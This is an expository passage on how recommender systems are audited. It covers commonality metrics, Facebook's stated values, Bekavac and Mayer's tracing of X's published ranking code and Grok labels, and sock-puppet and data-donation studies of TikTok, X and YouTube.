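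Accuracy tests can favour the majority even when they give every user equal weight. In the example of the 1,000 listeners, the list of ten hits matches all ten songs that each majority listener likes and five of the ten that each minority listener likes. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A system that matched 94% of the majority's songs and all of the minority's would score 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 100% = 94.6%. A company that picked the more accurate system would choose the list of hits, which has no local music.

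Researchers often run these tests on stored records, hiding part of each user's history and checking whether the system can predict it. Recommending a song that a listener would have loved but never came across therefore counts as a wrong answer. If the records come from Last.fm, a system also scores better for suiting the kind of people who use Last.fm.

Some critics object to the goal itself, so a better average would not satisfy them. Born (2022), in *Recommender systems as cultural technologies*, argues that industry and some of its critics focus too much on individuals when they consider the effects of recommendation. Music systems influence how taste develops across whole populations, and people listen as members of groups with a shared history. A score that measures only whether each listener got what she wanted can't capture changes in a musical culture.

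Georgina Born and three colleagues looked for another goal in public service media, such as the British, Canadian and Australian public broadcasters. These organisations are supposed to serve the public independently of government, though their independence can be fragile. They aim to offer a wide range of culture and to give people some experiences in common. A broadcaster with that aim might show a West African film to the whole country, including people who would never have chosen it. From this point of view, satisfying each person separately is one idea of what culture is for, and it suits companies that earn money by keeping subscribers.

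### Measuring what people have in common

Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, turned this aim into a number. Commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with a chosen category, such as films by women or films from West Africa. For m users and a category g,

C_g = F_1 × F_2 × ... × F_m

where each F is one user's familiarity with the category. Familiarity is the share of the category's items that a user has seen by the time she stops looking down her list. Since nobody knows where she will stop, the formula averages over the possible places:

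F = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) × (share of the category in her first k items)

The sum runs over every position k in the list. The parameter γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents users' patience, and a higher value means that they tend to read further.

A simplified example shows why the measure multiplies. A film service has four West African films, and its two users, Ana and Ben, each look at exactly ten recommendations.

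| West African films shown | Average familiarity | Commonality |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 4, Ben 0 | 0.5 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Ana 3, Ben 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| Ana 2, Ben 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The average is the same in every row, but commonality is highest when Ana and Ben see equal numbers. An ordinary personalised system would tend towards the first row if Ana had watched African films before and Ben had not.

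The researchers applied the measure to about twenty algorithms, using a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to about 3,900 films. Their categories included films by women, independent films and films from several non-Western regions. The more accurate algorithms tended to have lower commonality, with a correlation of −0.45 between the rankings by accuracy and by commonality (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The most accurate algorithm had very low commonality. A random ranking had much higher commonality, presumably because it shows everyone a similar small amount of each category.

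This trade-off did not hold generally. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) revised the method of combining categories and added music and books. The correlation between commonality and accuracy was −0.21 for films, +0.45 for music and +0.07 for books, so the more accurate music systems tended to have higher commonality. When the researchers mixed items from the chosen categories into personalised lists, commonality rose while accuracy fell gradually, so a service could pursue some of each.

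Commonality has assumptions of its own. It treats all users as equally unfamiliar with a category at the start, which is unlikely if some of them grew up in Senegal. If even one user sees nothing from the category, the score falls to zero, however large the audience. The measure also counts what people see, whether or not it interests them.

Somebody must also choose the categories. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to do this, drawing on communities that know the music, films or books and staying accountable to those communities. This makes the value judgement explicit, but it gives editors considerable power, and members of a community may disagree about what deserves promotion.

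### Designers' assumptions and older inequalities

Recommenders did not create most of the inequality in their data. Ferraro and colleagues point out that recommenders often favour popular English-language work from major producers, which the cultural industries already favoured. American music's share of radio charts around the world grew quickly from the 1960s, according to Matrosova and colleagues. Growth slowed from the 1990s, partly because countries such as France required radio stations to play local music. In the Last.fm sample that Lesota and colleagues used, Americans were 13% of the listeners, but American tracks accounted for 45% of the listening. A recommender that reproduced these listening patterns exactly would add no skew, but it would still recommend a lot of American music.

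Comparing recommendations with listening, as the bias formula does, is a reasonable first step in separating the recommender's influence from users' existing habits. If people play more local music than the system suggests, their habits can't explain the gap. But finding no gap doesn't rule out bias in the recommender, because earlier recommendations may have shaped those habits. The Deezer records mix songs users found for themselves with songs the service recommended. An auditor would want to separate these, and ideally to have records from before the recommender existed.

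Tests that change one part of the system at a time, such as the comparisons of six methods and of Last.fm with Deezer, give stronger evidence. But they examine only how the system operates, which Born separates from the culture of its makers and the culture of its users.

In Kyrgyzstan, an auditor would also need to know how many videos exist in each language. If YouTube has a thousand Russian Minecraft videos for every Kyrgyz one, even a search engine with no preference for Russian would return mostly Russian results. Children's videos in Kyrgyz exist, some from UNICEF and a state-sponsored channel, but someone would have to count them topic by topic.

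YouTube could help settle the question by showing a random half of users in Kyrgyzstan a more even mix of Russian and Kyrgyz videos, of similar quality, for words that the two languages share. If those users chose the Kyrgyz videos about as often as the Russian ones, neither supply nor demand would explain the present results, and the most likely cause would be how YouTube handles the ambiguous words. If they kept choosing Russian, the system would be reflecting an existing preference, though decades of compulsory Russian in Soviet schools and years of Russian recommendations may have helped form it.

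## Reading code and internal documents

An engineer at YouTube could look up how the search system handles a word that Kyrgyz and Russian share. Outsiders usually can't, so most of what they know about a recommender's design comes from papers the company wrote for other purposes. In a few cases they have also read the code.

### Facebook's values in its own paperwork

Facebook kept its News Feed formula secret and changed it constantly, so Michael DeVito (2017) studied the company's patents, press releases and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He borrowed from material culture analysis, which studies objects for evidence of their makers' beliefs. He identified nine values that determined which stories people saw: friend relationships, users' stated interests, their past engagement, preferences inferred from their behaviour, the age of a post, the platform's own priorities,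 relationships with pages, negative preferences and content quality. Friend relationships also influenced the other eight.

The nine do not include an event's importance to the public, which a newspaper editor would normally consider. Some, such as the age of a post, are closer to data than to values, although using age to promote new posts treats newness as good.

In June 2016 Facebook announced that its feed would show more posts from friends and family. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) said that the company relied on "a set of core values" when it made such changes. Fortune's *Facebook Offers a Rare Peek at How It Ranks Content* (2016) quoted Adam Mosseri, who managed the feed, as saying that "people have values and those values are reflected in how we make decisions".

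The announcement fits DeVito's finding about friends but only weakly confirms it, because he also relied on what the company chose to publish. Facebook had a reason to stress friendship that summer, since a news report in May had accused its Trending Topics feature of liberal bias. Patents have a different weakness, because a company may never use what it patents. DeVito treated one company presentation as authoritative partly because the speaker's name was on most of the relevant patents. Those patents are good evidence that she understood the system, but they don't show that she described it fully.

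A list of values also doesn't show how much weight each one gets. Even if Ben knows that friendship matters more than newness, he can't tell whether a friend's photo from last week will appear above a stranger's from this morning.

### An audit from inside the company

Employees can see much more. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage procedure for auditing an AI system before its release. The table applies the stages to an invented recommender that will demote posts a classifier labels as clickbait.

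| Stage | What the auditors do | In the clickbait case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose, the principles it should meet and the people it could harm | Ask which publishers might lose readers |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start a list of possible failures | Find out who defined "clickbait" |
| Artifact collection | Gather records of the data, models and design decisions | Check who labelled the training examples, and in which languages |
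| Testing | Try inputs that are likely to cause failures, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Submit honest headlines in a tabloid style |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Retrain the classifier, or cancel the feature |

The interviews matter because developers may build in ethical and political assumptions without noticing them. For the same reason, Raji and colleagues want the early review to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. One of their examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It would work badly for people whose culture treats a formal photograph as a serious occasion, a problem that a team with different habits might not foresee.

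Raji and colleagues also want auditors to question the metrics. Suppose one setting of the clickbait classifier catches 90 of 100 misleading posts but wrongly demotes 30 honest ones, while a stricter setting catches 60 and wrongly demotes 5. Choosing between them requires deciding which mistake is worse. Raji and colleagues call this a question about values, and the company has to state those values before anyone can answer it.

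Auditors in such an audit judge the system against the company's own declared principles. If those principles don't cover viewing time, a feed that keeps viewers up until two in the morning could pass. The auditors also share the company's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that the audit could turn into reputation management. They illustrated the procedure with hypothetical clients, so the paper doesn't show how well it works in a real company.

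### How rarely outsiders read code

In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms. In 135 of them, researchers collected a platform's output automatically, with or without imitating particular users. Another 32 relied on volunteers or paid participants. Only one was an audit of code. Urman and colleagues suggest that code audits are rare because large companies keep their code closed.

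*Coding the News* (Weber and Kosterich, 2017) examined 59 mobile news apps whose code was public, rather than large platforms. The researchers read more than 3,000 lines of code and found 134 places where the software sorted, filtered or prioritised news, as an editor would. 43% of the apps used sites such as Twitter, Facebook and Reddit to make their first guess at what a reader wanted. One app's code included Voice of America, which the US government funds, as a ready-made source of news in American English.

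A list of sources clearly builds a value into code, because an outlet that isn't on the list cannot appear. But a reader can't tell from the line that adds Voice of America whether the programmer admired its reporting or just found its data easy to import. These programs were also small, with an average of about 36,000 downloads a year. Two people can manage to read a few thousand lines of code, but X's recommender is about two hundred times as long.

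### Walking backwards through X's code

Twitter published much of its recommender's code in March 2023. Elon Musk promised that anyone interested could now work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. X published a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer used the 2025 version to test Musk's promise in an audit published in November 2026.

That version has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the software and data that produced it. X's public statements helped them choose where to look, but they accepted a claim about the code only if the code supported it. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help find and trace connections, then verified the results themselves.

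For each component, they first checked reachability, or whether the system that assembles the feed could call that code. If it could, they traced the component's inputs until they found the source or ran out of published material. They then put the component in one of four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
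| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A request to another system and the kind of answer that comes back | The labels that X's language model attaches to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

To show how this works, Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark, as seen by someone who doesn't follow that user. Suppose Ana is the paying user and Ben is the viewer.

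1. The system gathers posts by strangers from about 35 sources. Settings outside the published code determine which sources are active and how many posts each one supplies.
2. Filters remove Ana's reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate or something Ben has already seen. These rules are fully visible.
3. Other services supply Ana's checkmark status, an estimate of how well the reply matches Ben's interests and, if X has switched them on, the language model's labels. The auditor can see the requests, but not how these services produce their answers.
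4. A model called Navi predicts the chances of 15 responses from Ben. The model is missing from the release, and so are the weights that turn its predictions into a score.
5. The system reduces the score twice, once because Ben doesn't follow Ana and once because her post is a reply. With the default settings, each reduction multiplies it by 0.75, leaving 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the original.
6. More filters may remove the reply if the language model has labelled it as spam, violent, gory or adult. If it survives, it competes for a place in Ben's feed.

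An auditor can therefore tell that the default settings cut the score of a stranger's reply by about 44%, but not what the score was before the cut.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such "dead-ends", where working code depends on something X didn't publish. Two are ranking models, and two are scores that feed into ranking, one for a user's interests and one for an account's reputation. Three concern the language model's labels, two concern evergreen content, one concerns how X assigns its gold, grey and legacy checkmarks, and one is the software behind a video carousel. The last two are the weights and the switches that turn parts of the system on or off.

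The missing weights matter most for anyone asking what X rewards. The code has places for 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default. With those defaults, every post would score 0 and the system could not use the scores to rank posts. The real values must therefore come from elsewhere. Most of the 30 can be set anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so readers of the code can't even tell whether X rewards or punishes many of the responses.

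### Code that no longer runs

The reachability check prevented a serious mistake. X rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left much of the 2023 code in place. The old files contain 36 references to settings that the 2025 release doesn't define, including filters against "competitor" accounts and links. Someone who found those references could easily have announced, wrongly, that X was hiding its settings for suppressing competitors.

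Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 settings, with their default values, in the July 2023 version. The new feed never calls the files that use these settings. Bekavac and Mayer admit that their method would have produced false findings if they had not checked this.

This doesn't rule out that X demoted competitors in some other way, since so much of the system is missing. But an auditor can't assume that every rule in a published program is in use.

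### From a visible boost to a hidden one

In the first 2023 release, the code favoured people who paid for a checkmark. By default, it multiplied the score of a paying author's post by 4 for people who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. Suppose Ben follows neither Ana, who has paid, nor another author, who has not. If Ana's post scored 0.11 for Ben and the other author's scored 0.20, the boost would raise hers to 0.22 and rank it first. Checkmarked authors were also exempt from the usual rule that a post could reach strangers only if someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author. In July 2023 the code gained smaller multipliers, of 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

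By the 2025 version, these boosts had disappeared or survived only in code that no longer ran. Navi instead used the checkmark as one input in predicting how a viewer would respond. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether the checkmark raised or lowered a post's score, or by how much. The software for phone notifications was still connected to an older service that lists checkmarked posts first.

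The 2023 multiplier is a choice that anyone can read and dispute. Someone at Twitter decided that paying accounts should get more attention and set the amount. With Navi, engineers chose to include the checkmark, but training determined its effect. If the model favours paying accounts, this might be because users engage with them more.

Measuring the checkmark's effect requires more than reading the code. A researcher with access to Navi could do it by scoring the same post twice, with and without the checkmark.

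### Labels from a language model

The 2025 update also connected the feed to Grok, the large language model from Musk's AI company. When X switches this part on, the system attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post. These include whether Grok judges the post to be spam or "low quality", a score for "slop" (slang for worthless, mass-produced content) and the post's political leaning.

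The published code doesn't define any of these. It takes Grok's judgment as input and acts on it. Ana's video of the closed bridge might be shaky and angry but useful to everyone in town, and outsiders can't read the standard that determines whether it counts as low quality. X's engineers may have written a detailed standard into the prompt, the instructions they give the model. If they only asked for a quality rating, the standard comes from what Grok learned in training, and the engineers might not be able to state it either.

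A label's name is a poor guide to what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. A third party had posted files from the agent's system online, and these included a "safety blocklist" that contained the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The political label is the most sensitive. According to a comment in the code, it "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or score in the release that used it. However, if X turns on another setting, the system records how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each user. The code is consistent with X using this record either to check its feed for political bias or to profile the user's politics.

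Publishing the prompts would help auditors check the labels, but not fully. The system labels each post once and stores the answer. An auditor who later gave the same post to the same model might get a different label, and could not be sure whether the difference came from an error or from ordinary variation in the model's output.

### The 2026 rewrite

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten recommender. Bekavac and Mayer did not study it because it appeared after they had begun, and because X's help pages still referred to the older code. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the release lacked the ranking weights, the trained model and the advertising code, even though Musk had promised to include advertising and to update the release every four weeks.

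A large update came almost four months later. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, described the January code as readable but not runnable. The May version included a small trained model, so outsiders could at least run the process from start to finish.

In July Musk made a broader promise, to publish all of X's code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The next release, on 13 August, was ten to fifteen times the size of the previous one, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. It included the weights discussed earlier, which closed the largest gap that Bekavac and Mayer had found in the old system. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X still withheld, including the prompts for its content labels, the main model's trained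 parameters and some of the thresholds for judging how severe a violation is.

X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a piece of information that a person chose to calculate for the model, such as the number of likes a post received in the last hour. A heuristic is a rule of thumb. The new model, Phoenix, instead learns what to look for from what each user liked, replied to and shared.

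This does remove some choices. No engineer has to decide whether likes in the last hour matter more than likes in the last day. But X's documentation describes many other choices that remain:

- X's designers choose which 15 responses the model predicts. According to PPC Land, opening a link to another website was not among them in January, so a post earned nothing directly for sending readers to a good article. A model in the 2025 code, which was switched off by default, did predict that response.
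- The designers still set the weights.
- After scoring, the system reduces the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of strangers' posts. The August code also gives a bonus to new authors, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported.
- A separate service called Grox labels spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces X's rules.

Judgements about content have mostly moved to that last service. *x-algo*, a developer's guide to the May code, points out that Phoenix uses the identities of the post, author and viewer, and the record of who engaged with what, but doesn't read the post's text. Language models rate quality instead, including by scoring replies to large accounts from 0 to 3, where a 0 can lead to a spam label. The guide promotes a tool for gaining followers, so its advice deserves caution, but its description fits X's own account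 of the two systems.

The rewrite has therefore mostly moved the designers' choices rather than removed them. Some went from explicit rules into the selection of training data and others into prompts, both of which are harder to inspect than a multiplier of 4.

A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs to have his worldview programmed into the feed, because a model that has learned that anger holds people's attention will favour right-wing populists anyway. The code doesn't show whether this happens. Angry posts may attract replies, which raise their scores, but also blocks and reports, which lower them. The net effect depends on the trained model that X runs, and the small one it released in May is not a substitute.

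### What code alone cannot show

Outsiders can't confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). They would have to keep checking as the code changed. In 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied received only two substantial updates after its first release. Platformer reported in February 2023 that Musk's own posts had been given a special multiplier, but code published at the end of March can't establish what settings were active on the night of the Super Bowl.

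Bekavac and Mayer therefore want code releases to include the settings in use for each experimental group, the prompts used to produce the language model's labels, the measured accuracy of those labels, and a list of which parts of the program are active. They also want each release to match a dated version of the working system.

Even with a complete and current copy of the code, auditors would still have to measure its effects. Take the boost for paying accounts. If 2 of the 1,700 posts that the system gathers for Ben come from paying authors, multiplying their scores by 4 will hardly change his feed. If 800 do, those posts could fill the first several screens. The same code has different effects depending on who pays, who posts and whom Ben follows.

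Code also rarely records the reasons for a design choice, so documents are better evidence of them. Facebook's code would have shown an auditor that an angry reaction was worth five likes, but she would have needed the company's internal documents to learn that staff had warned about the consequences.

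## Probing a recommender with test accounts and donated data

An outsider who can't read a recommender's code can still give it inputs and record the outputs. For example, she can open an account, watch certain videos and note what the platform recommends next. Researchers call this a black-box audit. It can show how a recommender treats a certain kind of user, but usually not why.

Christian Sandvig and colleagues first set out designs for auditing platforms in 2014, and Jack Bandy revised their list in 2021. Bekavac and Mayer give the five methods in Bandy's version.

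| Method | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program |
| Direct scrape | Collects a platform's output automatically, without imitating a particular user |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs accounts that imitate certain users and records what each one sees |
| Carrier-puppet audit | Runs similar accounts whose actions can affect real people, for example by placing advertisements |
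| Crowdsourced audit | Asks real users for a record of what the platform showed them |

Data donation belongs in the last row. It and the sock-puppet audit are the main ways to study a personalised feed from outside.

### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, asked whether TikTok treated Democratic and Republican viewers alike. They compared the two kinds of account on how much material they received favouring their own party and how much favouring the other.

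Each week the team created 21 accounts. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts watched Democratic videos and three watched Republican ones. Three more in Georgia had no political history. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the work, describes a small set of Samsung phones with faked GPS positions, which the team wiped after each run.

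A script controlled the accounts. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from its party's channels. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid being detected as a bot. Other audits use much shorter scripts. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube before the 2022 French presidential election, using bots that each opened a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers repeated this more than 12,000 times.

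The accounts should differ only in the trait under study. Ibrahim and colleagues matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes. They also paired accounts from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of videos, so if one account watched 900 recommendations and its partner 700, they used the first 700 from each. The match was imperfect because the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. Watching commentators might lead to more partisan recommendations than watching officials, regardless of party.

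An auditor also needs to check that the platform's recommendations reflect the trait each account was trained to show. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used ten left-leaning accounts, ten right-leaning ones and five with no history. Before examining the comments, the researchers checked whether TikTok was recommending more left-leaning videos to the left-leaning accounts. Without this check, finding no difference in the comments shown to each group could simply mean that the training had failed.

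Then the auditor collects the recommendations. Escher and colleagues used each of their YouTube accounts only once, so nothing carried over between tests. They also kept the home page, search results, autoplay and sidebar separate, because a skew in one may not appear in another. Runs can also fail at this stage. The TikTok team attempted 567 runs but could use only 323, because phones lost their connection or TikTok shut accounts down.

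The remaining 280,000 recommendations were too many to label by hand, so the team studying TikTok used three large language models to classify each available transcript by whether the video was political and which side it supported or attacked. The team used the majority answer as the label. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that only 22.8% of the distinct videos had English transcripts. A check on other videos found a similar partisan mix, but the method misses political messages in images or music.

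Finally, the auditor tests whether the difference between groups could be due to chance. Two identical accounts can receive different videos, so she compares the gap between the groups with the variation within each group. Chance would almost never produce the partisan gaps found in the TikTok audit, which were 5.8 times their standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) in New York and Georgia, and 9.2 times in Texas.

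### Popularity as an explanation on TikTok

TikTok gave Republican accounts about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than it gave Democratic accounts. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans.

This could have happened because Republican videos were more popular. To test that, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated a TikTok that picked political videos at random, with each video's chance proportional to a measure such as its likes. If Democratic videos had 600 likes in total and Republican videos had 400, the simulated feed would be 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, so the Republican share minus the Democratic share would be −0.2. In the real recommendations, the difference was about +0.2. The team tried 48 versions using likes, comments, shares, followers and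 other public metrics. All of them produced a much smaller Republican lean than the real one, and most produced a Democratic lean.

But TikTok also records how long people watch each video, which outsiders can't see. Republican videos might have held viewers longer without attracting more likes. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the best combination of comments, likes, plays and shares. They think this is unlikely, but public data can't confirm that, because viewing time may follow a different pattern from likes.

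The team says it can't tell whether the skew came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the available content, or both. The accounts were only a week old, so they are better evidence of what TikTok recommends to new users than of what it recommends to people who have used it for years.

### What X shows someone who follows nobody

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used 120 test accounts on X that differed in whom they followed. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. None of the accounts clicked, liked or replied, so such reactions could not change their feeds. The researchers collected each account's main feed four times a day from October to 19 November 2024, which gave them 9.8 million posts.

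Because people see the top of a feed more than the bottom, the researchers gave each post a weight based on its position r. For a feed of 500 posts, the weight was

1.009 × e^(−0.012r)

A post in first place gets a weight of about 1, one in 50th place 0.55 and one in 200th place 0.09. These weights assume that the top fifth of the feed gets 70% of the user's attention. The researchers based this assumption on studies of TikTok and YouTube in which the top fifth of an account's videos received over 70% of its views. Those studies don't measure how far people scroll on X, so the weights are only a rough guess.

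The accounts that followed nobody saw more of the right than of the left.

| Authors counted | Right-leaning share of exposure | Left-leaning share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most visible | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| 50 most visible | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| 100 most visible | 31.4% | 20.8% |

The rest of the exposure went to authors the researchers did not place on either side. The accounts with balanced follows received a roughly even mix of recommendations, while partisan accounts mostly received recommendations for authors from their own side.

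X therefore appears to have shown new users a right-leaning feed by default, at least during those six weeks. But the figures don't show that its formula favoured the right. If right-leaning authors posted more in late 2024, or drew more replies, a formula that ignored politics could have produced the same figures. Running 300 accounts instead of 30 would reduce random noise but wouldn't settle this question, since all the feeds would draw on the same posts.

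### Separating the algorithm from the user's taste

A test account that clicks on every recommendation might end up watching extreme videos. But a real person with the same history might have found even more extreme ones on her own, in which case the recommender would have made her viewing less extreme. Records of real viewing, in contrast, show what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had followed the recommendations.

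Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined test accounts with donated data. They picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 were heavy in far-right videos. They ran four accounts for each history, in two phases.

1. All four accounts watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same evidence about each of them.
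2. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules: always take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the home page.

The difference between the accounts in the second phase estimates the pull of the person's own taste:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

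For example, if the person's next videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher means further right, and the top recommendations average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for her.

The difference was positive for all three rules and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It was small for centrists. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. In these tests, YouTube made partisans' viewing more moderate.

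The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a user starts watching different videos. Test accounts played 30 far-right videos and then videos from a centrist person's viewing history. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos, but the home page still showed a few after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but made no difference in the sidebar.

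This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was pulling ordinary viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the experiments ran. It doesn't cover the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce such recommendations. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the accounts squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. The measured "preference" may also partly reflect what YouTube had already recommended to the person.

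### Data donation, step by step

With data donation, the auditor uses data from real users instead of scripted accounts. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a recent example, a Stanford study of 715 X users. The researchers wanted to know how the feeds X chose for users compared with those users' stated values.

In one study, researchers recruited active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample would resemble the country. The participants agreed to install a browser extension that recorded both their algorithmic feed and their feed of followed accounts in September and October 2024. In other studies, people download their own history from the platform and send researchers the file. The file can cover months and include use on a phone, but it contains only what the company decided to put in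 it. An extension records the feed as it appears, but usually only on a computer.

The researchers also asked participants about their values and politics, which feeds don't record. They then labelled the posts and compared each person's recommended feed with their feed of followed accounts. Because each comparison is within one person, differences between people can't explain the result.

Posts from followed accounts tended to fit people's stated values, while X's algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, connected this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. People often replied to posts they disliked, and X then seemed to show them similar posts. The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

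The researchers only observed these users, so they can't be sure that the replies caused the change. Epstein would not say why Democrats were more affected. X may have had more right-wing content, or Democrats may have been more inclined to argue with it. An auditor could test the role of replies with two accounts that are identical except that one replies to hostile posts. But those replies would reach real people and could change what they see, which would turn the sock puppets into carrier puppets.

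Donated data are also better for describing behaviour than for explaining it. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) used donated data to study TikTok, but wrote that they did not aim to reverse-engineer the algorithm.

### Control against realism

| | Sock-puppet accounts | Donated data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose feed is it? | An invented user's, often only days old | A real person's, often with years of history |
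| Can the auditor change one thing at a time? | Yes | No |
| Can she reach rare or vulnerable users? | She can imitate them | Only if they volunteer |
| Main risk to people | Disturbing real users or counts | Exposing private information |
| Main source of error | Unrealistic behaviour, and detection as a bot | Volunteers who differ from other users |

Control over a test account is especially useful for checking what a platform claims about a user. TikTok, for example, explains why it recommended a video. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these explanations with what its sock-puppet accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The auditors could be certain this was false because they had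 scripted everything the account did. With a donated feed, they would also have needed the person's complete comment history.

An auditor who used TikTok's explanations as evidence about its algorithm would have concluded that comments affected what TikTok recommended to an account that had never commented. The false explanation doesn't show why TikTok recommended those videos, or that anyone meant to mislead. The company may attach stock phrases without checking them against the account's activity.

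*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) warns that details as small as an account's settings or the length of a session can alter an audit's conclusions, which is why realism matters. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet audits, found poor reproducibility, and concluded that audit findings remain valid only for a short time. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary from KInIT, the institute behind that study, recommends continuous audits, the same tests on several platforms, and bots that behave more like people.

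*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) suggests one way to build such bots. An AI agent with an invented background can react to each post instead of following a fixed script. This may look more human, but an agent playing, say, a young conservative could act out a stereotype, and the auditor would then be measuring the recommender's response to that stereotype.

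### How far users can change their own feeds

Most audits measure what a recommender shows. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, ask how much power users have over it. They say that to define such a measure, an auditor must state what she changes (the intervention), what she watches for (the outcome), and how she turns the outcome into a number (the metric). In the YouTube experiment, the intervention was changing the rule for choosing videos, the outcome was the videos watched, and the metric was their average partisanship.

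They use this recipe to define two measures. *Reachability* is how likely a user can make the system to recommend a particular item by changing her own ratings. For a user, an item j and the next k recommendations,

reachability = the highest probability of being shown j that any way of rating those k items can produce

A user's recommendations are *stable* if other people can do little to alter them. Sharma and colleagues measure instability as the largest change that one other user can cause in those recommendations by altering their own ratings. When stability is low, a dishonest seller, for example, could use fake ratings to change what strangers see.

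Both measures have a backward-looking and a forward-looking version. Suppose Ben's feed consists of cat videos. The backward version tests whether his feed would be more varied today if he had reacted differently to those videos. If so, Sharma and colleagues don't count the narrow feed as a violation of his agency. The forward version tests whether he can get dog videos from now on by responding to them. If nothing he does brings him dog videos, he lacks control.

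They tested the measures on the film ratings that Ferraro and colleagues used to measure commonality. Allowing five rating changes instead of one let users reach more films, but it also let others disturb their recommendations more. Matrix factorisation gave users more reach and less stability than a neural network that used the order of their ratings.

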